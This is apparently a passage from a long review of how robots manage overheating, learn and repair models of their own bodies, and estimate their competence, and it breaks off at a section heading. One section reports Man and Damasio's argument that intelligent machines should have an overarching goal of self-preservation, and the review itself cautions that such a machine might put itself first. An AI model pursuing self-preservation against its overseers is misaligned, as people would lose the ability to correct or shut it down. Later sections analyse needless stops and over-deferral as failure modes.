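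The estimate of core temperature matters because a motor's core can exceed its limit while the thermometer on the housing still reads below it. According to the datasheet values for one of Musashi's motors, a steady pull of 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg load, produces roughly 12 watts of heat. Within about ten seconds, the core is about 14 °C hotter than the housing. If the thermometer then reads 70 °C, the core is at about 84 °C, above the 80 °C limit that the researchers chose.

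Datasheets stop being accurate as motors wear. Kawaharazuka and colleagues ran a new motor and one with over half a year of use at 200 newtons for 90 seconds, and the motors' housing temperatures ended up about 15 °C apart. The air around a motor deep inside the body can also heat up. So the software learns five corrections while the robot operates, four to the flow of heat and one to the air temperature. It uses the model to predict the housing temperature over 30 seconds of recorded data, then adjusts the corrections to reduce the squared error between the predicted and measured temperatures.

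The researchers first tried this on a simulated motor whose properties differed from the datasheet. The corrections settled after about 20 minutes, although the one for air temperature remained noticeably wrong. The estimate of the core temperature also improved, even though the software learned only from the housing temperature. In tests with ten other simulated motors, the software learned more slowly and less consistently than when it had access to the true core temperature.

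On a real motor, learning improved the predictions of the housing temperature. The researchers could not measure the motor's core temperature, so they inferred from the simulation that the estimate of it had improved as well. This weakens the evidence, because the core is the part the system is meant to protect.

### A learned limit compared with a fixed one

The controller uses the estimate to forecast 30 seconds ahead and searches for a schedule of maximum tensions that brings the core to 80 °C quickly and then holds it there. If a muscle pulls harder than the schedule allows, the software lets out wire until the tension falls.

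In a test on one real motor, the muscle pulled at about 200 newtons against a fixed point. The permitted tension began to fall after about 70 seconds, and the controller began to reduce the muscle's pull after about 90. Kawaharazuka and colleagues say that a fixed limit would have to be about 100 newtons to keep the core below 80 °C. The learned model therefore allowed twice that force for about a minute and a half, which might be long enough to lift something too heavy to lift under the fixed limit. When they ran the system on Musashi's left arm, peak tension fell from about 350 to about 250 newtons as the motors warmed up.

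A fixed limit can also become unsafe. By the equations above, a steady force of 100 newtons keeps the core at about 64 °C when the surrounding air is at 30 °C, but pushes it past 80 °C if the air inside the robot reaches about 46 °C. A learned model can adapt to such a change, but it is dangerous when it is wrong. In simulation, a controller that used the uncorrected datasheet values let the core go far above 80 °C.

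A thermometer that sticks at 30 °C is a harder case. By the same equations, the estimated core temperature would never exceed about 62 °C, even at 300 newtons, the most the controller permits. The software would therefore not reduce the force while the real core burned out.

The system has a partial defence, because each correction has a physical meaning. A large change in the four heat-flow corrections suggests that something has broken. In simulation, this check took 400 seconds to flag a stuck thermometer and 600 seconds to flag a jammed muscle, in which the motor kept pulling at 200 newtons while the tension readings looked normal. The real motor neared its limit in about 90 seconds at that tension, so both warnings would probably have come too late to save it. The check seems better suited to gradual wear, and a robot would still need a separate cut-off for sudden faults.

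Kawaharazuka and colleagues warn that reducing the force, as their controller does, can change the movement of the whole body and cause severe trouble for walking. A robot may fall if its knee weakens in mid-step, whereas an arm that weakens may only lower its load. The researchers suggest giving the limit to the software that plans movements, so that the robot doesn't start movements its motors can't finish.

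### Walking robots that spread the heat

Three studies from 2026 aimed to make four-legged robots walk in ways that heat their motors less. All three used reinforcement learning to train controllers in simulation, then ran them on real robots. The main difficulty is that a training episode lasts seconds, while a motor takes many minutes to heat up, so the software gets little feedback on whether the robot can keep walking that way.

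Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, gave the controller the temperatures of all 12 leg motors and penalised it for breaking this rule:

rate of heating ≤ γ × (T_max − T)

The rule allows a motor to heat up quickly when it is cool but not at all when it is at its limit, and the constant γ sets how strict the rule is. The robot learned to walk with its body higher, a posture in which the same torque supports more weight. It also kept this cautious gait when its motors were cool, which made it worse on slopes and stairs.

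In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) left an ordinary walking controller unchanged and trained a second one to correct it as the motors warmed up. In simulated trials that began with the motors at 58 °C, 2 °C below the limit, this reduced the share of trials that ended in overheating from about 70% to below 10%. But the robot drifted off its planned path in about 70% of trials on stairs and 45% on slopes, because it changed direction when its motors heated up quickly. On a staircase, this could easily be more dangerous than overheating.

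Ségas and colleagues removed temperature from the controller's inputs. They fitted a thermal model of the Go2 and used it during training to predict each motor's eventual temperature if the robot kept walking in the same way. The reward penalised the highest predicted temperature. Ten extra watts of heat warm a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but raise its eventual temperature by about 20 °C, so a bad gait shows up in the forecast almost at once.

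| Study | Robot, load and route | Ordinary controller | Heat-aware controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Unitree A1, 3 kg, flat ground | Overheated after about 7 minutes | Walked for about 27 minutes, until the battery ran out |
| Wan and colleagues | Unitree A1, 3 kg, 650 m outdoors | Overheated after about 5 minutes | Finished in about 13 minutes |
| Ségas and colleagues | Unitree Go2, 5 kg, flat ground | Overheated after 19 minutes | Walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out |

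These comparisons rest on very few runs, but the differences are large. In the Go2 comparison, the room was 4 °C warmer for the heat-aware controller, which should have put it at a disadvantage. The outdoor run by Wan and colleagues is weaker evidence about heat safety, because the motors stayed below 50 °C and the robot never had to operate near its limit.

The Go2's thermal model is also the most thoroughly tested of those described here. Over 21 runs not used to fit it, including some on a second robot, its predictions differed from the sensors' temperature readings by less than 1 °C on average.

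The finished Go2 controller doesn't use this model while walking. It has learned a gait that heats the motors less, so its thermal limit is only implicit, and it can't detect a motor overheating for a new reason, such as a damaged bearing. In that case it depends on the factory shutdown at about 86 °C. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a governor that would adjust the robot's speed using live predictions from the model.

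### Rewarding an agent for keeping its balance

A robot often has several internal conditions to manage at once, and improving one may worsen another. Animals face the same problem and solve it through homeostasis, the regulation of internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within a range that supports life. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward that an agent can learn from. Each internal variable hᵢ has an ideal value, or set point, hᵢ*. The agent's drive D measures how far it is from all its set points:

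D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how strongly large deviations count. If both equal 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance to the set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before the action − D after the action

Suppose a robot's charge is 30 units below its set point, and a charger adds 20 units of charge but also 10 units of heat. If the robot starts at its ideal temperature, charging reduces the drive from 30 to about 14, for a reward of about 16. If it starts 40 units too hot, charging raises the drive from 50 to about 51, for a reward of about −1, and the robot would do better to cool down first. Designers don't have to write a separate rule for each combination of charge and temperature.

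Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also minimises its total deviation from the set points if it discounts the future, giving later rewards less weight. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an agent would receive the same total for letting a motor get dangerously hot and then cooling it as for keeping it cool throughout.

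Even with discounting, the reward does not enforce a safety limit. The drive rises smoothly with temperature, even at the point where a motor burns out, so an agent could accept brief, destructive overheating in exchange for enough charge unless its designer added a hard limit.

The theory also explains how animals prevent deviations. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a warning cue each day before injecting them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, and when the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response from the homeostatic reward. A robot might similarly learn to charge before a long trip, though a false forecast would leave it worse off, as it did the animals.

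### A charger in a hot zone

Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018) gave a small wheeled robot a version of the charging problem in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*. A red lamp in its arena marked both the charging station and a hot area. The robot failed if its charge ran out or its temperature reached 55 units, and a run ended after 29 minutes.

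Their system, CogSis, simulates a flock of virtual agents that moves between two points of attraction, one for charging and one for cooling. The charging point pulls harder as the battery drains, and the cooling point pulls harder as the robot heats up. The flock's position determines whether the robot approaches the lamp, moves away from it or wanders. A simple memory stores which colour of lamp goes with charging and which with heat.

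The comparison robot used fixed thresholds of 2.5 units for charge and 25 for temperature. It failed in 6 of 13 runs, while the CogSis robot failed in 1 of 13. The difference in survival times was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The failure counts alone are less conclusive, since two equally good controllers would differ by this much about 7% of the time. Other fixed thresholds might also have done better. An earlier, easier experiment is hard to interpret, because the CogSis robot survived longer according to the text, but the fixed-threshold robot did according to the table of results.

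The robot's charge and temperature were simulated, so it was never in danger of overheating. The researchers built in the decision rule instead of having the robot learn it from a homeostatic reward, and they switched off further learning during the tests. The experiment supports weighing needs against each other, but it does not test Keramati and Gutkin's reward.

### Machines with something at stake

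Some researchers want internal regulation to do more than protect hardware. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) observe that AI research often defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of self-preservation, as living things do. In animals with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and help guide behaviour. A machine that regulated itself similarly might gain its own source of motivation and a new way to judge its actions.

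Man and Damasio look to soft robotics for suitable bodies. They propose to start the design by "introducing vulnerability" (quoted in ScienceAlert) instead of adding armour or processing power. They expect such machines to function better across a range of environments and to have equivalents of feelings. The first claim is easier to test than the second. Even if both are true, the machines would not necessarily be safer for people, since a machine with a stake in its own survival might put itself first.

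*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tests the idea in software. A neural network classifies images of handwritten digits, and the digits can alter its learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example. "Ingesting" a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raises it. At regular intervals, the network identifies a digit, simulates how accurate it would be on recent images with and without the change in rate, and chooses the option that scores better. Misidentifying a digit can therefore impair the network's later learning.

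The researchers then swapped the labels of randomly chosen digits during training. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps per pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The self-regulating network was slow to lower its learning rate again when conditions became calm, which may have made it less accurate in those periods.

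This shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the rules change quickly, but not that vulnerability itself helps. The researchers compared their network with one that had a constant rate and one whose rate changed randomly. They did not compare it with a network that used the same simulation to set its rate but did not itself depend on the digits, or with standard methods for adjusting learning rates. The network had no body and no option to decline a task.

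Lee and colleagues offer a more general design, though their paper contains no experiment. They would separate an agent's internal variables from those of the outside world, let the two affect each other only through limited channels, and tie the agent's main reward to the internal ones. An animal goes where it knows there is food when it is hungry and can explore when it is well fed, and they suggest that an artificial agent could use its internal state to make the same choice.

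Candia-Rivera's framework is the most detailed of these proposals. It has a homeostatic part that keeps internal variables within bounds, an allostatic part that anticipates threats to them, and an enactive part that explores in order to learn about both the world and the agent itself. In its simplest form, the agent's reward is

reward = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

where the cost grows as internal variables leave their preferred ranges, and λ sets how much that matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. The formula alone can't guarantee that, because a large enough task reward outweighs any finite cost. The full framework adds a layer that puts stability first, and the guarantee would have to come from there.

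The framework also requires an agent to estimate its internal state, keep it within bounds, respond to its own uncertainty, and change its goals when its internal state requires it. Musashi's heat controller meets the first two requirements, at least for estimated temperatures, but does not change the robot's goals. CogSis comes closer to changing goals, since the robot switches between charging and cooling, though its readings are simulated. Candia-Rivera proposes to test the framework by removing its parts one at a time and in combination, but has not yet run those tests.

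### Lasting longer and stopping safely

These experiments measured temperatures, running times, survival and accuracy, but not whether a robot stopped more safely. The heat-aware robots walked for longer, which is useful, but a robot that lasts longer may also be further from help when its battery runs out. Musashi's software displays the estimated core temperatures in colour so that a person can spot a problem and step in, but the researchers did not test how well people used the display.

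When Wan and colleagues trained a single controller to avoid heat on difficult terrain, the robot ended up standing still, which the researchers counted as a failure. Candia-Rivera lists excessive avoidance and over-deferral among the ways an anticipatory system could go wrong. Any test of safer stopping would have to count such needless stops and record where and how the robot came to rest. For example, it could compare a robot that sits down on a landing because it predicts overheating with one that loses power halfway up the stairs.

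## Robots that learn and repair a model of their own body

A robot's controller usually assumes that the robot's body keeps the same shape. If a leg snaps or a link bends, the factory-supplied body model is no longer accurate, and the robot may fall or hit something. Since 2006, roboticists have built robots that learn a model of their own body from experience and correct it after damage, usually so that a damaged robot can move again. A robot could also use such a model to recognize when it should stop, provided that the model is accurate or the robot can detect when it isn't.

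### A robot that experiments on itself

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University presented a four-legged robot that could work out how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints, an angle sensor on each joint, and two tilt sensors on its main body. At the start, the software had eight limb segments but no information about which connected to which. Each candidate self-model was a small physics simulation in which the segments formed a chain, a branching tree or some other flat arrangement.

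The method had six steps:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software searches for 15 candidate self-models that would have tilted in the same way.
3. It simulates possible movements on all 15 candidates and chooses the one for which their predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software revises the candidates to fit all the data so far.
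5. After 16 cycles, the software takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a way to walk forward.
6. The robot walks that way. If its sensors later record something unexpected, it starts testing itself again.

The third step selects movements that help the robot distinguish between candidate models. Suppose two candidates fit the data equally well, but one has a full-length right leg and the other a short one. Waving the leg in the air might tilt the body by about the same amount in both, so the robot would learn little from it. If pushing down with the leg would tilt the body by 10° in one and 3° in the other, a single push could rule one out.

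Earlier robots had recovered from damage by physical trial and error, but this took hundreds or thousands of tests, which are slow and can cause further damage. Bongard's robot made 16 physical movements per run, while its software ran about 250,000 simulations.

The researchers tested whether choosing the movements helped by comparing the method with two baselines that used random movements. One baseline made all 16 movements first and then fitted the models. The other alternated between moving and fitting, as the full method does. The researchers ran each of the three methods 30 times, with the same number of movements and similar computing effort. The full method found the correct arrangement of limbs more often, and its final models were more accurate on average. With random movements, alternating was no better than fitting the models at the end, so the benefit came from choosing informative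 movements.

The method was still unreliable. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) point out in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* that only half of the runs produced a correct model.

Bongard and his colleagues then used the best model to plan 30 gaits and ran each one on the robot. The robot consistently moved forward, which it did not do with 30 random gaits. The distances it traveled differed from the model's predictions, probably in part because friction is hard to simulate.

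Next, the robot lost the lower part of one leg. The software started from its best earlier model, kept the arrangement of limbs fixed and let their lengths vary. It again identified the shortened leg better when it chose the movements itself than when they were random. It then planned a different gait, and the robot kept moving forward.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

The robot had no independent record of its shape to check its self-model against, but it could measure how much its candidate models disagreed with one another. Across the 30 runs of the full method, runs with more disagreement tended to have less accurate models. The rank correlation was 0.425 (p < 0.02), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

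This is the experiment's most important result for safety, because it gave the robot a signal of how little it knew about itself. A robot with 15 body models, unlike a robot with one, can compare the models' predictions and detect when they conflict. It could then move slowly, test itself further or ask for help. The novice walkers at the edge of a drop seemed to lack such a signal.

The signal was fairly weak. A correlation of 0.425 means that disagreement accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the ranking of errors, which is enough to pick out better models on average but not to be confident in any particular one. The correlation also compares separate runs. A robot in use would need a threshold for how much disagreement is too much at a given moment, and the experiment did not set one.

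Candidate models can also agree and all be wrong. After the damage, the candidates could differ only in limb length. If a motor had jammed instead, none of them could have represented the fault, and they might all have converged on the same wrong limb length to account for it.

The software chose movements based on disagreement. The researchers used agreement to judge which of the 30 runs had gone best, so they could plan gaits with the model from that run. The robot never used agreement or disagreement to decide against walking.

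### Learning a body from images

Bongard's method relied on a simulator that already had the right number of limbs. Later systems learn a robot's shape from images and need less information in advance. The full-body model by Chen and colleagues, which predicts whether a robot arm will occupy a given point in space, learned from about 7,900 real poses. Five depth cameras, which measure distance as well as colour, recorded the arm in each pose. Recording took more than 17 hours, at about 8 seconds per pose. The model was accurate to about 1% of the size of the workspace.

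To detect damage, the software compares the body shape it predicts with the one the cameras record. If the error has grown, something has changed. The software then searches for the joint angles that would best explain the observed shape. Comparing these with the angles it commanded can reveal the type of fault.

Chen and colleagues tested this by unplugging one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90°. The inferred angle stayed near 90° whatever the command, so the software diagnosed a motor failure. In another test, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The inferred angles matched the commands, so the software attributed the error to a change in the arm's shape. After either change, the model needed about 50 new observations to relearn the body.

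The software could choose only between these two explanations, and the researchers left cases where both are true to future work. Such cases could well be common, because a fall can bend a link and break a motor at the same time.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Their robot arm turns and tilts at its base, so a fixed camera records it from many angles, much as if the camera were moving around the arm. For any pose, a neural network predicts two numbers for each point in space. One is the density, which indicates whether the arm fills that point, and the other is whether the camera has a clear view of it. The software then computes each pixel of the arm's silhouette by adding up the products along the camera's line of sight:

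pixel = Σ (density × visibility)

Training reduces the squared difference between these silhouettes and the real ones. The network therefore learns a three-dimensional shape from flat images, without being given the arm's dimensions.

To simulate damage from an overload, Hu and colleagues replaced one link of the robot arm with a bent copy. The model's predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera images, but it recovered its accuracy after training on new images of the bent arm. This procedure detects a change in the body and updates the model to match, but unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, it has no separate step to identify the fault.

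### When the camera is at fault

Hu's system extracts the arm's silhouette by colour, which works when a dark arm moves in front of a plain white background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) tested the same method against backgrounds of colourful leaves, pigeons and an ordinary laboratory. The paper scored each extracted silhouette by dividing its overlap with the true silhouette by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. The colour method scored between 0.15 and 0.25, partly because it mistook dark objects in the laboratory for parts of the robot.

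The remedy is a neural network that learns to label each pixel as robot or background, with help from the robot's motion. It scored between 0.67 and 0.71 on the same scenes, a large improvement, though about 30% of the combined area was still mislabeled.

Rezvani and colleagues also added blur, random black and white pixels, and the grainy noise of a poor sensor to the images. Each multiplied the self-model's error by three to five. With that much error, the model would probably have been less accurate than simply looking up the stored image with the most similar joint angles. Using a different filter for each kind of noise brought the error back close to its original level. But the researchers knew which filter to use because they had added the noise themselves. A robot working outdoors would first have to identify what was wrong with its images.

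This weakness also affects damage detection. The visual systems infer damage from a mismatch between the predicted and observed body, and a dirty lens can produce the same mismatch as a bent arm. A robot that confused the two could replace an accurate body model with a wrong one. A second sense might prevent this. If readings from the joint sensors and a motion sensor still match the old model, the fault is more likely to be in the camera than in the body.

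### Finding the damaged leg from a motion sensor

Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025) used no cameras in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*. Their six-legged robot has three segments in each leg and one cheap motion sensor on its body. The software uses the sensor's readings of roll (tilting sideways), pitch (tilting forwards or backwards) and yaw (turning).

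In every half-second window, the software calculates the difference between the robot's highest and lowest roll, and does the same for pitch. In a healthy robot, these differences stay below 5°. If either difference stays above 5° for two seconds, the software reports damage. In one test, the robot lost two legs while walking, but its pitch still varied by less than 2°, so the software had to rely on roll.

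The software then works out which legs are damaged. A leg may be whole, or it may have lost its last segment, its last two segments or all three. With four possible conditions for each of six legs, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible bodies. The software simulates a small number of them walking with the robot's normal gait and scores each one:

error = Σ (|roll difference| + |pitch difference| + |yaw difference|)

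where each difference is between the simulated and recorded angle at one moment. It keeps the bodies with the lowest errors, mixes and alters them to produce new candidates, and repeats the process for 20 rounds. Before the comparison, a filter removes fast vibrations and corrects for delays in the recording.

The software identified the damaged legs correctly in 16 of 18 tests, taking about nine and a half minutes each time. In the other two tests, only one leg was damaged, but the software identified a healthy leg as damaged too. This is the safer kind of mistake because it leads the robot to underestimate its abilities. The software was less accurate at estimating how many segments a leg had lost, because a short stump that never touches the ground hardly affects the body's motion. The real robot was also heavier than the simulated one, because the experimenters had locked the "missing"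 segments out of the way instead of removing them. In a further test on a sandy, rocky 7° slope, the software again identified both damaged legs correctly.

Farghdani and colleagues avoided random test movements because these could damage the robot further. Bongard's robot had to move in unusual ways to find out what was wrong, which is risky when a leg might be about to break. Diagnosing damage from ordinary walking needs only a short recording, and the robot could then stay still while the software works. But ordinary walking may not include the movement needed to identify the damage.

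### Recovering without a diagnosis

Koos and colleagues question whether a damaged robot should try to work out what is wrong with it. They argue that Bongard's method can waste effort on parts of the body that don't matter for the task, and that a gait that works in simulation may still fail on the real robot. Building an accurate model can also take many physical tests; they cite other projects that needed about 240 for a six-legged robot and about 400 for an arm.

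Their alternative, T-Resilience, keeps the self-model of the undamaged robot and learns when not to trust it. The software uses the old model to simulate a population of 100 gaits. From time to time, the robot tries one of these gaits, picked at random, and measures with its own camera how far it gets. The software records the gap:

gap = |distance predicted by the self-model − distance travelled|

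The software compares the distance that the self-model predicts for a gait with the distance the robot actually travels. It learns to predict the gap between the two for untested gaits from the pattern of feet that touch the ground. It then searches for gaits that are fast in simulation and likely to have a small gap. Suppose the self-model predicts 60 cm for a gait that uses a broken leg, but the robot travels only 15 cm. For another gait, which holds that leg in the air, the model predicts 40 cm and the robot travels 38 cm. The gaps are 45 cm and 2 cm, so the search moves towards gaits like the second, even though the software never determines that the leg is broken.

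Koos and colleagues tested T-Resilience on a six-legged robot with missing legs, broken legs and failed motors. With 25 physical tests and about 20 minutes of running time, it consistently found much better gaits than Bongard's method and two trial-and-error methods that used no self-model. They accept that skipping the diagnosis may make gaits slightly less efficient, but in their experiments the extra speed and reliability were worth it.

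T-Resilience learns a rough map of where the robot's predictions fail. This map is arguably closer to a model of the robot's capability limits than an exact description of its shape would be, because it relates directly to what the robot can do.

Later methods extend this approach. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) call these "control-adaptation" methods, in which a robot searches for working behaviour without first modelling its own condition. With a good simulation, they can find entirely new ways of moving after severe damage. But many rely on the damaged robot still resembling its simulation. The methods also suit well-defined tasks best and do not improve the robot's model of its own body.

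### What a diagnosis adds for safety

Avtges and colleagues built a soft wrist for a robot arm from six flexible plastic lattices. A camera inside measures how far the wrist has bent, and a learned model estimates the force on it from that measurement. If the wrist is cut or burned, the same bend corresponds to a different force, so a robot that kept using the old model would misjudge how hard it was pressing. This could be dangerous if the robot were touching a person.

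Their software holds 30 typical patterns of damage and learns how to weight the force predictions from each of them:

estimated force = Σ (weight × force predicted for that pattern)

The researchers had the wrist trace a curved surface by feel while a robot arm moved it along. Before any damage, the wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After they burned one lattice and cut another, the wrist lost contact and could not finish. Once the model had adapted, contact returned to 85%. To learn the weights, the software needs some reliable force readings, such as those from a separate sensor or an object of known mass. Avtges and colleagues warn that slow adaptation is risky because a partly broken robot may get worse while gathering data.

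The methods differ in what they need after damage and in what they find out about it:

| System | New data after damage | Computing or running time | What the software learns about the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard and colleagues | 16 chosen movements | About 250,000 simulations | Which limb is shorter |
| Chen and colleagues | About 50 camera observations | About 8 minutes | Whether a motor has failed or the shape has changed |
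| Farghdani and colleagues | A recording of ordinary walking | About 9.5 minutes | Which legs are damaged |
| Koos and colleagues | 25 test walks | About 20 minutes | Which gaits to avoid, but not why |
| Avtges and colleagues | 60 seconds of movement | 4.5 seconds | A mix of typical damage patterns |

An explicit diagnosis can help a robot with decisions it has not yet faced. A gait that T-Resilience finds on a flat floor may fail on stairs or with a heavy load, and the robot would have to try it to find out. If the software has established that the front left leg is missing its lower segment, it can simulate the stairs first and may find that the robot should not attempt them. The robot can also report the diagnosis, so that a technician knows which motor to repair and an operator can decide whether the job is still worth doing.

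Some recovery methods require a diagnosis of the fault. Kawaharazuka and Ikemoto (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Body Schema Learning Enabling Abnormal-State Adaptation in Musculoskeletal Robots*, simulated an arm with two joints and six wire "muscles". Their learned body schema starts from random muscle lengths and tensions and refines them step by step until they fit the desired posture. If a muscle snaps, the software constrains its tension to zero, and if a motor jams, it prevents the wire from getting any longer in the model. The body schema can then search for another way to hold the posture without retraining. This requires a separate way to identify which muscle has snapped or which motor has jammed.

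A wrong diagnosis could be worse than none, since it might lead a robot to put its weight on a broken leg, so updating a body model is a safety decision. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) notes that humanoid robots will have to keep their body models current for years as parts wear out, break and get replaced. The survey finds that current safeguards for self-updating robots largely overlook changes to the body model, and it recommends that every update pass a check before it takes effect, under human oversight.

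### Body models for robots run by vision-language models

Some recent robots use a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images, to make decisions. The model has broad knowledge of tasks but little information about the particular robot it controls. For example, it may be able to determine how to write a digit but not where the tip of the marker is relative to the robot's hand.

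Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Body*, supply this information through a separate body model that the vision-language model can query. To place the tip of a marker on paper, for instance, the software computes

hand position = desired tip position − offset from hand to tip

The offset depends on how the robot is gripping the marker, so the software discards it when the grip changes. The finger dimensions are part of the permanent model. The software can also check whether the whole arm can follow a path, because an arm may be able to reach a point without having a continuous route to it.

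The system, KnowBody, starts from a single recording of the robot putting bread in a basket. Lou and colleagues compared it with the same vision-language model running in Codex, OpenAI's standard software for agents. Each system tried each of four tasks four times.

| Task | KnowBody | Standard software |
|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Push an apple onto a sheet of paper | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
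| Write a digit with a marker | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Pour water into a bottle | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All tasks | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

A difference this large in the totals would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But KnowBody also adds separate checks of whether each step worked and a more organised record of past actions. The comparison tests these together with the body model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the body model alone.

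KnowBody's software distinguishes three reasons an action can fail: the robot did not make the movement, the body did not respond as the model predicted, or the movement went as planned but did not have the desired effect. Only the second counts as evidence against the body model. For example, a marker may leave no ink because it is dry, in which case changing the robot's estimate of its own dimensions would make things worse.

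It also has the kind of check that Nguyen and colleagues call for. The software adopts a change to the permanent body model only if the change proves more accurate on new data, and applies it only after the current task ends. The software doesn't use lessons from past tasks that relied on the old estimate until it has tested them again.

### A margin of safety around the skin

Most of these models represent the robot's body but not the space close to it, where the robot could hit people or objects. Animals treat this space as special. A grazing animal moves away when something comes within a certain distance, and some monkey neurons respond both to a touch on a body part and to an object approaching it. In *Peripersonal Space and Margin of Safety around the Body* (2016), Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues gave the iCub humanoid a similar margin. They point out that robot controllers usually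 concentrate on the hand or tool, leaving the rest of the body "numb".

The iCub in this study has touch sensors over much of its body. For each sensor, the software learns to predict whether an approaching object will touch it, based on the object's distance and its time to contact, which is distance divided by speed. Each time an object approaches, the software records whether it touches the sensor, and gradually builds an estimate of the probability of contact for each combination of distance and time to contact.

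The training loosely follows an infant's development. The robot first touches one arm with the other hand and uses its joint angles to work out where the hand is. It then repeats this while following the hand with its cameras. Finally, it learns from other objects that approach its skin. The researchers supplied the body's dimensions and the positions of the touch sensors, so the robot learned only the margin around the sensors.

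Each sensor with a high enough probability of contact contributes to a movement away from the object, so the robot can pull back its forearm before anything touches it, even when the object is far from its hand. Roncone and colleagues found that the robot could learn the margin in real time through simple interactions and use it to avoid objects. They also used the same margin to make the robot reach for an object with any part of its body, by reversing the direction of the movement.

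### Few robots use the self-model to stop

Apart from the iCub's avoidance movements, these systems mostly use the self-model to keep the robot working. None of the experiments tested whether having a robot halt or call for help when its self-model predicts failure prevents harm.

The closest example is a simulated test by Chen and colleagues, in which the arm had to touch a target without hitting a block. For 95 of 100 tasks, the planner found a path that the self-model predicted would be free of collisions. The arm attempted only those tasks and succeeded on 92. The other five tasks resemble refusals, but the researchers did not report whether a safe path existed for them, so the refusals may have been unnecessary. In the three failures, the arm acted on wrong predictions. A wider margin around the block might have prevented them, but would probably have led to more refusals.

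While the robot arm built by Hu and colleagues was collecting training images, its software checked whether each joint came within 0.5° of its target within one second. If a joint did not, the software treated this as a collision and stopped movement in that direction. The arm did not yet have a self-model, so this protection came from a fixed rule.

KnowBody combines a learned model of the robot's body with fixed limits on its movement. The body model returns "unknown" when a question goes beyond its evidence, which can prompt the vision-language model to look again before acting. A separate program checks every movement against joint and workspace limits that learning can't change, and it can reject movements the body model has allowed. But Lou and colleagues counted a trial as a failure whenever the robot could not finish on its own, so a sensible decision to stop would have lowered its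 score.

Farghdani and colleagues' six-legged robot already has most of what it would need to stop in time. Its alarm sounds after about two seconds of unusual motion, while the diagnosis takes more than nine minutes. The robot could lower itself to the ground when the alarm sounds and wait for the diagnosis before deciding whether to walk on. The researchers tested the alarm and the diagnosis but did not connect either to a stop.

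## Robots that estimate their own competence

A robot with an accurate model of its body can still fail at a job. A delivery robot with working wheels and a full battery may never arrive because the road is blocked, its map is old or its software chose a poor route. To decide whether to set out, it needs to estimate how well it will do the task in the current conditions. Roboticists call this competence self-assessment. Some robots make the estimate by simulating the task many times before they start. Others compare their surroundings with places they have been, or look for signs of trouble inside the neural network that controls them.

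### Five reasons for doubt

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework called factorized machine self-confidence. Its running example is a driverless truck that has to deliver doughnuts before a motorcycle gang intercepts it and steals them. The truck has to infer the gang's position from roadside sensors. A dispatcher, who does not know how the software works, decides whether to send the truck out.

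The framework splits the truck's confidence into five factors:

| Factor | What it measures | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the software has turned the person's wishes into the right goals | The dispatcher changes the instructions, and the software may have misread them |
| Model and data validity | How well the software's model of the world matches what the robot observes | The model divides the roads into sections that are too coarse |
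| Solver quality | How good the plan is, taking the model as given | The planner has time to try only a few routes |
| Expected outcome | Whether the plan is likely to produce acceptable results | The truck has to make a distant extra stop before a tight deadline |
| Historical performance | How similar tasks went in the past | The truck did badly on the same roads before |

One overall score would not show what is wrong. If solver quality is low, the truck may only need more computing time. If the expected outcome is poor even with the best possible plan, more computing will not help, and the dispatcher should keep the truck at the depot or relax the deadline.

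The factors also depend on one another. A finer model of the roads improves model validity, but the planner then needs more time to find a good route, so solver quality may drop. Israelsen and colleagues worked out only two factors in detail, expected outcome and solver quality. To judge solver quality, the software compares its plan's results with those a trusted but slower planner would get. A learned model predicts the slower planner's results, since running that planner every time would remove the benefit of using a faster one.

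### Turning simulated runs into a score

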